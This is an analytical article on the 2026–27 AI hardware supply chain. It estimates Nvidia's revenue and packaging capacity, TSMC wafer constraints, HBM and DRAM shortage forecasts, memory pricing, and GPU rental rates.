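Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, up 12% from the October quarter. But the January quarter has an extra week (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), so revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia usually beats its forecasts, and it beat the one for the October quarter by about 7%. If it does that again, weekly revenue will rise by about 12%, still well below the 20% rise in the October quarter. Limited supply could explain this slowdown, but so could weaker demand, and the forecast doesn't show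 which is responsible.

### How many Blackwells a packaging wafer makes

Blackwell's interposer covers about 2,800 square millimetres, 3.3 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 25 interposers, but large squares waste space on a round wafer. If each interposer is 53 millimetres on a side, 17 will fit, in rows of two, four, five, four and two. Allowing for the gaps between them, 16 is a reasonable estimate.

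Suppose TSMC adds 10,000 packaging wafers a month, gives them all to Blackwell, and 95% of the packages work. It can then finish:

10,000 × 16 × 0.95 = 152,000 Blackwells a month

That is about 1.8 million a year. At roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they would fill 3.6 gigawatts of data centres.

Blackwell, like Rubin, has two processor dies of nearly the maximum size, so one processor wafer supplies about 18 of either chip. The 160,000 Blackwell packages would need about 8,900 processor wafers and, at eight stacks each, 1.28 million stacks of HBM a month. Each packaging wafer therefore needs nearly one processor wafer.

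At this ratio, if CoWoS capacity rises by the reported 70,000 wafers a month in 2027, TSMC will need about 62,000 more processor wafers a month to fill it. Total N3 capacity is due to rise by only about 50,000 wafers a month, and some of that will go to CPUs and network chips. To use all the new packaging capacity, TSMC would have to move many phone wafers to accelerators or start making more accelerators on N2. If it does neither, wafer supply will again limit accelerator output, and some packaging lines will sit idle.

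The same method suggests that Blackwell now uses roughly two-fifths of TSMC's packaging capacity, if that capacity was around 100,000 wafers a month in the middle of 2026. Quarterly revenue of $87.6 billion, at $25 billion a gigawatt, is 3.5 gigawatts, or about 1.75 million Blackwells. At 15 working packages a wafer, those chips took about 39,000 wafers a month. The share could be higher, because using $25 billion a gigawatt probably understates the number of chips.

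Packages are likely to get bigger as designers add more processors and memory to each accelerator. If a package were twice as large as Blackwell's, only about seven would fit on a wafer instead of 16. Even if CoWoS capacity doubled, it would then produce slightly fewer accelerators than before, though each would do far more computation.

### Nvidia's orders and supply commitments

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue a full year ahead for the first time. It expected growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs until January 2028. Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100%, but Nvidia said it couldn't get enough supply to meet them. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year.

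If Nvidia's revenue this year is set at 100, customers want 200 next year and Nvidia can supply 170, so demand is 18% above supply. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If customers' forecasts haven't changed, demand is now 14% above supply.

A gap of that size is smaller than the 30 to 50% that analysts assumed for TSMC's wafers. It is also based on forecasts, which customers can inflate or revise freely. When Rasgon asked what growth would be without supply limits, Huang said it would be "a lot higher" than the forecast of 70% but gave no number.

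Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the eight quarters to mid-2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts through 2030, but Nvidia didn't say how much of that is only planned. Rasgon put Nvidia's earlier outlook at $1 trillion over three years and estimated that the August forecast added about $200 billion.

The supply commitments are firmer because they are purchases Nvidia has agreed to make. They rose 40% in the October quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. In April, Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments at almost $100 billion, although he may have been counting fewer kinds of contract. Shilov puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

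Nvidia's products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter. At that rate, its $390 billion of commitments would cover more than three years of production. If revenue grows by 75% and the gross margin falls to 72–73%, as Nvidia expects, costs in fiscal 2028 will be about $200 billion, so the commitments would cover nearly two years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that most of the commitments fall within the first three years and that they give the company confidence in its growth forecast.

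Some of the increase will cover higher prices rather than more chips. Kress also said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. If the price of a component doubles, Nvidia's commitment for that component doubles for the same number of accelerators.

Revenue growth can also overstate growth in the gigawatts supplied. Suppose a company sells $400 billion of Blackwell systems in one year and $700 billion of Rubin systems in the next. Its revenue rises by 75%, but if Blackwell sells for $25 billion a gigawatt and Rubin for $40 billion, the capacity it supplies rises by only 9%, from 16 gigawatts to 17.5. Nvidia's actual sales will mix the two generations in both years, so the gigawatts it supplies should grow by more than 9%, but probably by much less than 75%.

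Nvidia's supply commitments support both sides of the dispute over how long the shortage will last. They show that Nvidia is confident enough in demand to take on large obligations to its suppliers. But they also give those suppliers a reason to build factories, which Goldberg expects to cause a glut. If he is right, Nvidia will have to pay for parts it can't sell.

### Why Blackwell's growth says little about N3

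Until August 2026, Nvidia's growth depended very little on N3, because Blackwell uses the N5 family. Blackwell's record sales show that supplies of N5 wafers, packaging, memory and electricity were all growing, but the sales don't show whether TSMC can make enough N3 wafers for Rubin.

In the October quarter, the first real test, Nvidia sold about as many Rubins as it had predicted, which suggests that N3 supply didn't fall short of its plan. But Nvidia knew how many wafers it would get when it made that prediction, so the target already allowed for a shortage, and meeting it isn't evidence that the shortage is easing.

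Some of the extra N3 capacity also reduces Blackwell production, since TSMC was still converting N5 tools to N3 in July. AI companies therefore gain only the difference between what the extra Rubins can do and what the lost Blackwells would have done. That gain may be large, since Rubin is the better chip, but counting only the new N3 wafers would overstate it.

The flat results for older products fit this explanation. TSMC's N5 revenue hardly changed in the third quarter, and Nvidia's revenue from everything except Rubin fell slightly. They could also mean that customers were waiting for Rubin and wanted fewer Blackwells. If that were the main reason, Blackwell delivery times would shorten and its rental price would fall, while Rubin stayed scarce. Anyone who looked only at Blackwell would then wrongly conclude that the whole shortage was over.

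### Why computing power grows faster than wafers

The research group Epoch AI measures supply by computing power instead of revenue or wafers. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), it estimates the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter up to mid-2026. This quarterly total grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5 times a year.

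The growth rates get larger at each step from the factory to the data centre. TSMC's total wafer capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. CoWoS capacity, which is mostly for AI, grew by 60 to 73% in 2026. The computing power of new AI chips grew by about 150% a year. AI's rising share of production explains the first jump, and better chips explain much of the second:

growth in computing power = growth in packaging wafers × growth in computing power per wafer

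If packaging grew 1.6 to 1.73 times and computing power grew 2.5 times, computing power per packaging wafer grew by about 45 to 55% in a year. This is approximate because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same months. New designs fit more arithmetic units on each wafer and can calculate with shorter numbers, which take less silicon and energy.

Manufacturers report much larger improvements. Nvidia says Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra. That figure probably describes a task that suits Rubin especially well. If it were typical of all work, AI companies would need very few new data centres.

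Epoch's second estimate, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), covers how much work all the AI chips sold to date could do together running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. An agent reads a lot of data from memory for each word it produces, so it benefits more than other programs from the larger, faster memory in recent chips.

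Epoch expects this growth to slow, and a simple example shows why it probably will. Suppose companies own 100 old chips that each do one unit of agent work, then buy 100 new ones that each do 3.6 units. The number of chips doubles, but capacity grows 4.6-fold, from 100 to 460 units. The next year they buy 200 more of the new chips, doubling the number again. Capacity then grows only 2.6-fold, from 460 to 1,180 units, because most of the existing capacity already comes from new chips. To repeat the first year's growth, they would need another improvement of the same size.

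Epoch's figures give some support to the view that the shortage is temporary. The sixfold growth of 2023 came just before waiting times for the H100 fell sharply in early 2024, so very fast growth in supply can end a queue. Supply is now growing less than half as fast, but from a much larger base, and demand may not keep up for long.

Still, fast growth in supply doesn't mean that a shortage is ending. Suppose demand for computing power is 20% above supply, and supply grows 2.5 times a year:

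| Yearly growth in demand | Demand compared with supply after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4% below | 23% below |
| 2.5 times | 20% above | 20% above |
| 3 times | 44% above | 73% above |

In every row, supply grows more than sixfold in two years. If demand doubles each year, the shortage ends within 12 months, but if demand triples, the shortage is larger at the end than at the start.

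## Whether memory supply will catch up

Forecasts for memory vary more than forecasts for any other part of an AI accelerator. Some analysts expect a glut by 2028, while the chairman of one memory company expects the shortage to last another ten years. Until new factories open, memory makers can produce much more HBM only by cutting production of ordinary DRAM, so a shortage of one soon affects the other.

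### Why HBM takes so many wafers

To make HBM, a manufacturer prints DRAM dies on a wafer, then etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with copper to carry signals vertically. It grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair, cuts out the dies, and stacks eight or 12 of them on a base die that connects the stack to the processor.

The copper connections take up space, so each gigabyte needs more silicon than it would in ordinary DRAM. Choi Jeong-dong of TechInsights, a chip research firm, says stacking and testing also increase the number of wafers needed. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer goes on correctly 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work but only 89% of 12-layer stacks do, and each failed stack wastes its good dies.

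If a gigabyte of HBM takes up twice the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, and only two-thirds as many of the dies end up in a working product, HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte (2 ÷ ⅔). This matches the SemiAnalysis estimate. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4's successor. HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack as the previous generation, which probably explains part of the increase.

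If a share *x* of wafers moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and HBM needs *k* times as many wafers per gigabyte, total memory output falls by:

x × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, all making ordinary DRAM, and each makes one unit of memory. It moves ten of them to HBM.

| | Before | After, if k = 3 | After, if k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DRAM | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| HBM | 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
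| Total | 100 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

Total output falls by 6.7% or 7.5%, and buyers of ordinary DRAM lose 10%.

The actual shift is already larger than this. The SemiAnalysis estimates imply that HBM makes up about 9% of 2026 DRAM demand in gigabytes. Because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as other DRAM, meeting that demand would take 22–28% of the industry's DRAM wafers.

### How much memory each accelerator needs

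Blackwell has 192 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of eight layers. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 288 gigabytes because their stacks have 12 layers. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, the version after Rubin, to have about four times as much memory as Rubin, or six times as much as the original Blackwell. Part of that increase would come from making the accelerator bigger, since Nvidia's announced design for Rubin Ultra had four processor dies instead of Rubin's two. Memory per die would only double.

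The HBM figures leave out the memory attached to the CPUs. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as in a Blackwell rack, and each CPU serves two accelerators. Converting everything to the amount of ordinary DRAM that the same wafers could have made gives:

| Per accelerator | Blackwell | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Wafers per gigabyte of HBM, compared with ordinary DRAM | 3 times | 4 times |
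| Half of one CPU's memory | 256 GB | 768 GB |
| Total, as ordinary DRAM | 832 GB | 1,920 GB |

A Rubin therefore uses about 2.3 times as much memory-wafer capacity as a Blackwell, although it has only 50% more HBM. Even if HBM4 still needed only three times as many wafers, the total would nearly double. Google's and Amazon's new accelerators are also moving from eight-layer to 12-layer stacks.

### Prices, margins and supply already sold

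The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). The memory makers have not held their prices down during the shortage as TSMC has. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter. That is an operating margin of 80%, after research and administrative expenses as well as production costs.

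Despite high prices, some buyers still have to wait for memory chips. Team Group, a Taiwanese company that assembles memory chips into modules, told investors in November that its suppliers were delivering less than their contracts required. It had to buy the rest on the spot market at prices 30 to 50% higher.

Customers have already committed to buy much of the 2027 supply. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said customers had committed to more than 75% of the company's 2027 output, including a large part of its HBM (Ehsan, 2026, *Micron Blew Past Estimates*). SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Counting deals still under negotiation, it says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). Unsigned deals make up much of that total, so the signed share is a better measure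 of firm demand.

Micron's contracts are stricter than ordinary orders because customers have to pay whether or not they take the chips. 鲍, in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*, puts the 26 agreements at about $150 billion, with some running until 2031. But Micron expects revenue of $61.5 billion in one quarter, so the agreements equal less than eight months of sales at that rate. Customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. The contracts would soften a slump for Micron, but they don't guarantee revenue close to its current level through 2031.

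Long-term contracts also make memory scarcer for everyone else. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The sources probably meant the supply left for smaller buyers after the makers have served their contract customers, since total production is unlikely to fall that much while the makers are running their factories for record profits. Han's earlier article, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026), links the worsening imbalance between supply and demand to long-term contracts.

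### Why high DRAM prices discourage HBM production

Higher profits used to give memory makers a clear reason to move wafers to HBM. By March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on HBM or passed them, according to Chiam and colleagues. Ordinary DRAM prices had risen while much HBM pricing stayed fixed, because makers agree on HBM prices well in advance.

A wafer makes three to four times as much ordinary DRAM as HBM. To bring in the same revenue per wafer, a gigabit of HBM therefore has to sell for three to four times as much as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. The DDR5 contract prices imply:

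| | DDR5 price per gigabit | HBM price needed for equal revenue per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $0.54 | $1.63–2.18 |
| September 2026 | $3.00 | $9–12 |

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. If ordinary DRAM stayed at its September price, a wafer of HBM4 would bring in only 25 to 61% as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. HBM also costs more to stack and test. (The largest buyers may pay less than the quoted DDR5 price, so the true gap could be smaller.)

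Memory makers still have reasons to produce HBM. They have contracts to fill, they want to keep Nvidia as a customer, and ordinary DRAM prices have collapsed after earlier booms. But ordinary DRAM has higher margins, which discourages them from adding more HBM. Chiam and colleagues predicted that HBM prices would rise in the 2027 negotiations, and Micron's results suggest they did. Micron said its 2027 prices were sharply higher, which narrowed the margin gap with ordinary DRAM but did not close it.

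HBM4 is also hard to make. Nvidia wanted each connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and in March memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields. Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung at the time, but it has since reported shipping HBM4 in high volume for its lead customer's platform, so it may have caught up.

### What weaker phone and PC sales would free

Expensive memory raises the price of phones and PCs, which reduces sales and leaves more DRAM for servers. Chiam and colleagues estimated how much memory would be freed in 2026 if consumer shipments fell by different amounts. The last column of the table below shows how much HBM manufacturers could make instead with the same wafers.

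| Fall in consumer shipments | Memory released, million gigabits | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | 40–53% |

In the 25% case, the memory released equals nearly 80% of HBM demand in gigabits. The slump would help less than that figure implies, because the released memory is ordinary DRAM, and its wafers would make only a third or a quarter as much HBM.

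SemiAnalysis expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15% and thought memory makers had already planned for it. IDC, a market research firm, now expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, according to Herbst. If shipments of all consumer devices fell by that much, this would free up DRAM equal to just under 5% of demand. Manufacturers would free up a little more if they put less memory in each phone or laptop.

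Even so, a consumer slump could free enough memory for more accelerators than the freed processor wafers could make. If each Rubin takes 1,632 to 1,920 gigabytes of wafer capacity, a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free enough memory for about 1.8 to 2.1 million Rubins and their CPUs. A quarter of the N3 wafers for smartphones would make only about 700,000 Rubins. But much of the freed memory would go to ordinary servers, which also need more DRAM because cloud companies are replacing old servers and AI agents need more CPUs. Chiam and colleagues expected growth in server demand to more than offset weak consumer sales for two years.

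### When new memory factories will open

Most of the large additions to supply will arrive in 2028 or later. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix's new site in Yongin, South Korea, could add DRAM from 2028, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). Micron is putting most of its extra spending into cleanrooms that open from late 2028, so much of their output will probably arrive in 2029 or later.

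| Company | Project | When it could add supply | What it would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | Yongin | From 2028 | DRAM |
| Samsung | Fifth line at Pyeongtaek | 2028, on the schedule it set in late 2025 | Memory |
| Micron | New cleanrooms | Openings from late 2028 | Memory |
| SK Hynix | Indiana | By 2030 | HBM packaging |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Four fabs in southwestern South Korea | Probably 2030 or later | Memory |
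| CXMT | Expansion in China | Already growing; no firm date for the rest | Mostly ordinary DRAM |

SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM, so it won't increase the number of DRAM wafers. The four fabs in southwestern South Korea are by far the largest project, at 800 trillion won (about $600 billion). But the government aims to prepare the industrial site within five years, so the fabs won't affect a shortage in 2028. Team Group plans to open a plant in 2027, but it makes memory modules and has to buy the chips from other companies.

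SK Hynix's spending so far doesn't look like a reckless expansion. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, about a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from a one-off gain on another investment. IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to memory makers deliberately holding back supply because they prefer profit to volume. A lack of cleanrooms also limits how much equipment SK Hynix can usefully buy.

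The Chinese memory maker CXMT is growing fastest. Its DRAM revenue rose 716% in the year to the second quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in a report carried by Webull. Higher prices account for much of the increase. If CXMT's prices had risen fivefold over that year, its volume would have grown by about 63%.

CXMT sells almost nothing in North America but has about 30% of the Chinese DRAM market, according to Dan Kim, TechInsights' chief strategy officer. Choi expects its new capacity to go mainly into ordinary DRAM for now. That could still increase HBM supply, because more competition in ordinary DRAM would encourage Samsung and SK Hynix to move wafers to HBM. MS Hwang of Counterpoint doubts that Chinese capacity alone will soon stop prices from rising.

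### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters who expect the shortage to ease early give most weight to new supply. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands and demand patterns shift (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). It expects growth to continue through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 as AI applications change. Wang, in DIGITIMES, raises the possibility of a glut by 2028 and reports that investors were reconsidering whether record spending on AI data centres would lead to oversupply. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, calls 2028 the likely turning point, when several new production sites begin to ramp up.

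Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, expects the worst of the memory shortage to last until the middle of 2027 and does not expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028. Samsung forecasts a shortage through 2028 because it takes time to build fabs and install equipment. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in the company's fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He says Micron has no "line of sight" to a balance between supply and demand, even with the cleanrooms the industry plans to build.

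SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, also argues that the next downturn will be milder than past ones because AI customers increasingly want customised memory, according to 赵 in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心*. A maker that produces chips for a specific customer is less likely to build up unwanted stock, but if that customer cancels, the maker will struggle to sell the chips to anyone else. So customisation makes a slump milder only if the customer has to pay, as Micron's customers do.

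Adata's chairman, Chen Li-bai, expects the longest shortage, saying it could last another decade despite the expansions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*). Adata, like Team Group, sells memory modules.

TechInsights, a research firm that doesn't sell memory, also expects a long shortage. Kim told a seminar in September that it would last far longer than a few quarters, because AI demand is growing fast, fabs take more than three years to build and HBM uses so many wafers. Slow construction alone wouldn't prolong the shortage past about 2029. HBM would worsen the shortage each year only if its share of production or the number of wafers it needs per gigabyte kept rising. A very long shortage would therefore depend mostly on AI demand continuing to grow fast.

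*The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares Kwak's forecast with that of Intel's chief executive, who saw no relief until 2028. CSIS also published Howell's warning about memory overcapacity, which is compatible with either forecast because a glut could follow the shortage.

Gartner's February report *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) predicted tight DRAM supply through 2030, with no material rebalancing before 2028. Gartner also expected the supply of NAND flash, the memory used for storage, to stay tight through 2027. TrendForce now expects NAND prices to start falling in early 2027, so Gartner's NAND forecast looks doubtful.

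| Forecaster | Sells memory? | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmaintell | No | Narrower gap in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 |
| DIGITIMES | No | Possible glut by 2028 |
| Counterpoint | No | Turning point in 2028 |
| TrendForce | No | Ordinary DRAM prices fall from early 2028 |
| Intel's chief executive | No | No relief until 2028 |
| Team Group | Yes | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
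| Samsung | Yes | Shortage through 2028 |
| Micron | Yes | Much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028, no end in sight |
| Gartner | No | Tight through 2030 |
| SK Hynix | Yes | Shortage until the end of 2030 |
| TechInsights | No | Much longer than a few quarters |
| Adata | Yes | Could last another decade |

No company that sells memory expects the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028. These companies know their orders and construction plans better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Investors seem unconvinced by the longest forecasts. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were more than 50% below their mid-year peak, despite the company's record profits and its prediction that the shortage would last until 2030.

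### TrendForce's forecast of lower prices

TrendForce became more cautious in November. At a Seoul event on November 18, it predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, then by less in most quarters of 2027:

| Quarter | Expected price rise |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter | 3–8% |
| Third quarter | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter | 0–5% |

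Together, these increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. On November 27, TrendForce said prices might stop rising in the second half of 2027. It expected the first broad fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In a weaker scenario, where server companies buy less and the supply chain runs down its stocks, the first fall would come in the last quarter of 2027.

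第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) gives TrendForce's reasons for caution. Suppliers and buyers were reviewing their plans because of possible changes in US policy, in Nvidia's financing of neoclouds and in the flow of advanced chips between countries. Some Chinese cloud companies had already reduced their orders for server DRAM, but North American companies bought much of what they gave up, so DRAM was still short. The shortage could end if the larger North American buyers also cut their orders.

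Spot prices also show a small sign of easing. On November 27, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, down 0.7% from the previous trade, according to 권. That was 26% above September's contract price, slightly less than the premium of 30 to 50% that Team Group had reported. If contract prices rose by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, the premium was even smaller. A few days of lower prices are weak evidence, but we would expect the premium to shrink if buyers were becoming less desperate.

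Customers also can't keep spending a rising share of their budgets on memory. In August, before the downgrade, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rose by 50%. Spending on memory would then more than double, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

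Data centres also need processors, buildings and power equipment, so it would be hard to expand them rapidly while all other spending fell. Either total spending would have to rise faster or memory prices more slowly. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026.

### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Some of the forecasts are compatible because they measure different things. The gap between supply and demand could narrow in 2027 and still leave buyers short, and prices could fall in early 2028 but remain several times higher than in 2025. Other forecasts conflict. Sigmaintell expects a smaller gap in 2027, while Micron expects a larger one. Micron also expects much tighter supply in its fiscal 2028, which runs from about September 2027 to August 2028 and includes the months when TrendForce expects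 prices to start falling.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from assumptions about how fast demand will grow and when new factories will matter. Suppose demand is 15% above supply at the end of 2026, and supply grows by 20% a year until the new factories open and by 35% a year afterwards. With these invented numbers, supply first catches up in:

| Yearly growth in demand | If the new factories add supply from 2028 | If they add supply from 2029 |
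| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 20% | 2029 | 2030 |
| 30% | 2033 | 2036 |

The table covers nearly the whole range of forecasts, from a glut in 2028 to another decade of shortage, as Adata predicts. A one-year delay moves the end of the shortage by a year or less if demand grows by 20% or less, but by much more if demand keeps growing almost as fast as the expanded supply. In every row, differences in demand growth matter more than the delay. In the 30% row, demand and supply must both keep growing quickly for at least seven years, so a decade of shortage depends on much stronger assumptions than a shortage until 2029.

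If ordinary DRAM becomes cheaper in 2028, HBM won't necessarily become plentiful at the same time. At the top of TrendForce's HBM4 price range, the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip would have to fall from $48 to between $22 and $29 before a wafer of HBM brought in as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. Below that price, memory makers would have a stronger reason to move wafers to HBM, so accelerator makers might get more HBM only after ordinary DRAM prices had fallen by about half.

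## Whether demand will hold: orders, prices, financing and electricity

More HBM would let chipmakers build more accelerators, but the size of the shortage also depends on how many accelerators buyers want and can afford. In late 2026, AI use was still growing quickly, while some rental prices and many technology shares were falling.

Buyers can inflate a demand forecast without paying anything, but they pay for every hour they rent an accelerator. Rents are therefore better evidence of real use, although renters may be spending investors' money. Revenue from people who use AI is the best evidence that the demand can last.

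### What renters paid in 2026

Old accelerators became more expensive to rent during 2026. In October 2025, an H100 cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis. A year later, an index of completed neocloud deals was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rise of about 60% is approximate because the two measures may cover different kinds of contract. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but some owners presumably accept less than they advertise.

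Rents on newer chips rose faster and then slipped. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that B200 rents in late November were 48% higher than in late August, even after falling about 9% from their peak. The B200 is a Blackwell, the B300 is a Blackwell Ultra, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory. The B200 and B300 rents below come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The falls come from Ornn's index of rental deals, measured a few days earlier.

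| Chip | Rent in late November, dollars an hour | Fall from its autumn peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | 9.52 | 9% |
| B300 | 10.85 | 24% |

An H200 rented for more than twice as much as an H100. Most of the difference probably comes from contract length, since short contracts cost far more per hour. The H200's extra memory can't explain a gap that large. Rents from two sources may cover contracts of different lengths, so comparing them can wrongly suggest a boom or a slump.

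The most discussed price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips from its own data centres. It cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The story spread widely, including to Taiwan's 自由時報 in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but these accounts all rest on one SemiAnalysis report to clients.

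SpaceX cut its price from about 40% above the market rent for a B300 to roughly the market rent. It had been charging small customers a premium for scarcity and could no longer get it. That is a sign the shortage was easing, but it doesn't mean Blackwells had become cheap.

The 50,000 H200s are also only about 0.3% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan estimated in June would ship in 2026. Anthropic may have newer chips on the way, and its contract let it leave on 90 days' notice. According to SemiAnalysis, as cited by Parekh, SpaceX moved first because most of its leases are short and it wants tenants before many new Nvidia chips arrive in 2027.

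A new American rule probably lowered rents too. Since November 19, suppliers have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies, including those in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead. American rents could then fall because the rule has removed some bidders, even if customers find AI as useful as before.

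The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that the whole market is weakening. He says rents are rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections and falling for smaller ones that don't need them. Musk has chips to rent out, so he benefits if customers believe this. But the same split appeared in 2024, when small H100 clusters were cheap while the industry was still short of chips.

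### What old chips show about demand

Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020 and was still in heavy use five years later. In November 2025 Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, told CNBC that all his company's A100s were booked. He also said that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

Full bookings are weak evidence of a shortage, because once a company has bought a chip, it makes sense to run it as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. If an A100 and its share of the server and cooling use 0.8 kilowatts, the electricity costs about 6 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner would therefore keep renting out A100s even in a severe glut, at a very low price.

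The price Intrator got for the H100s is much better evidence. A customer who pays nearly the original rent for a three-year-old chip probably can't get enough new ones.

### AI use is growing faster than spending

AI companies sell their models' output by the token, a fragment of a word. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell steeply in 2026 while chip rents rose. It attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used far more AI as a result, but their spending on it slowed sharply.

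Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. This counts against the view that experienced users always find more to spend on. But it is based on one company's data on American businesses, which may miss what the largest companies pay under direct contracts.

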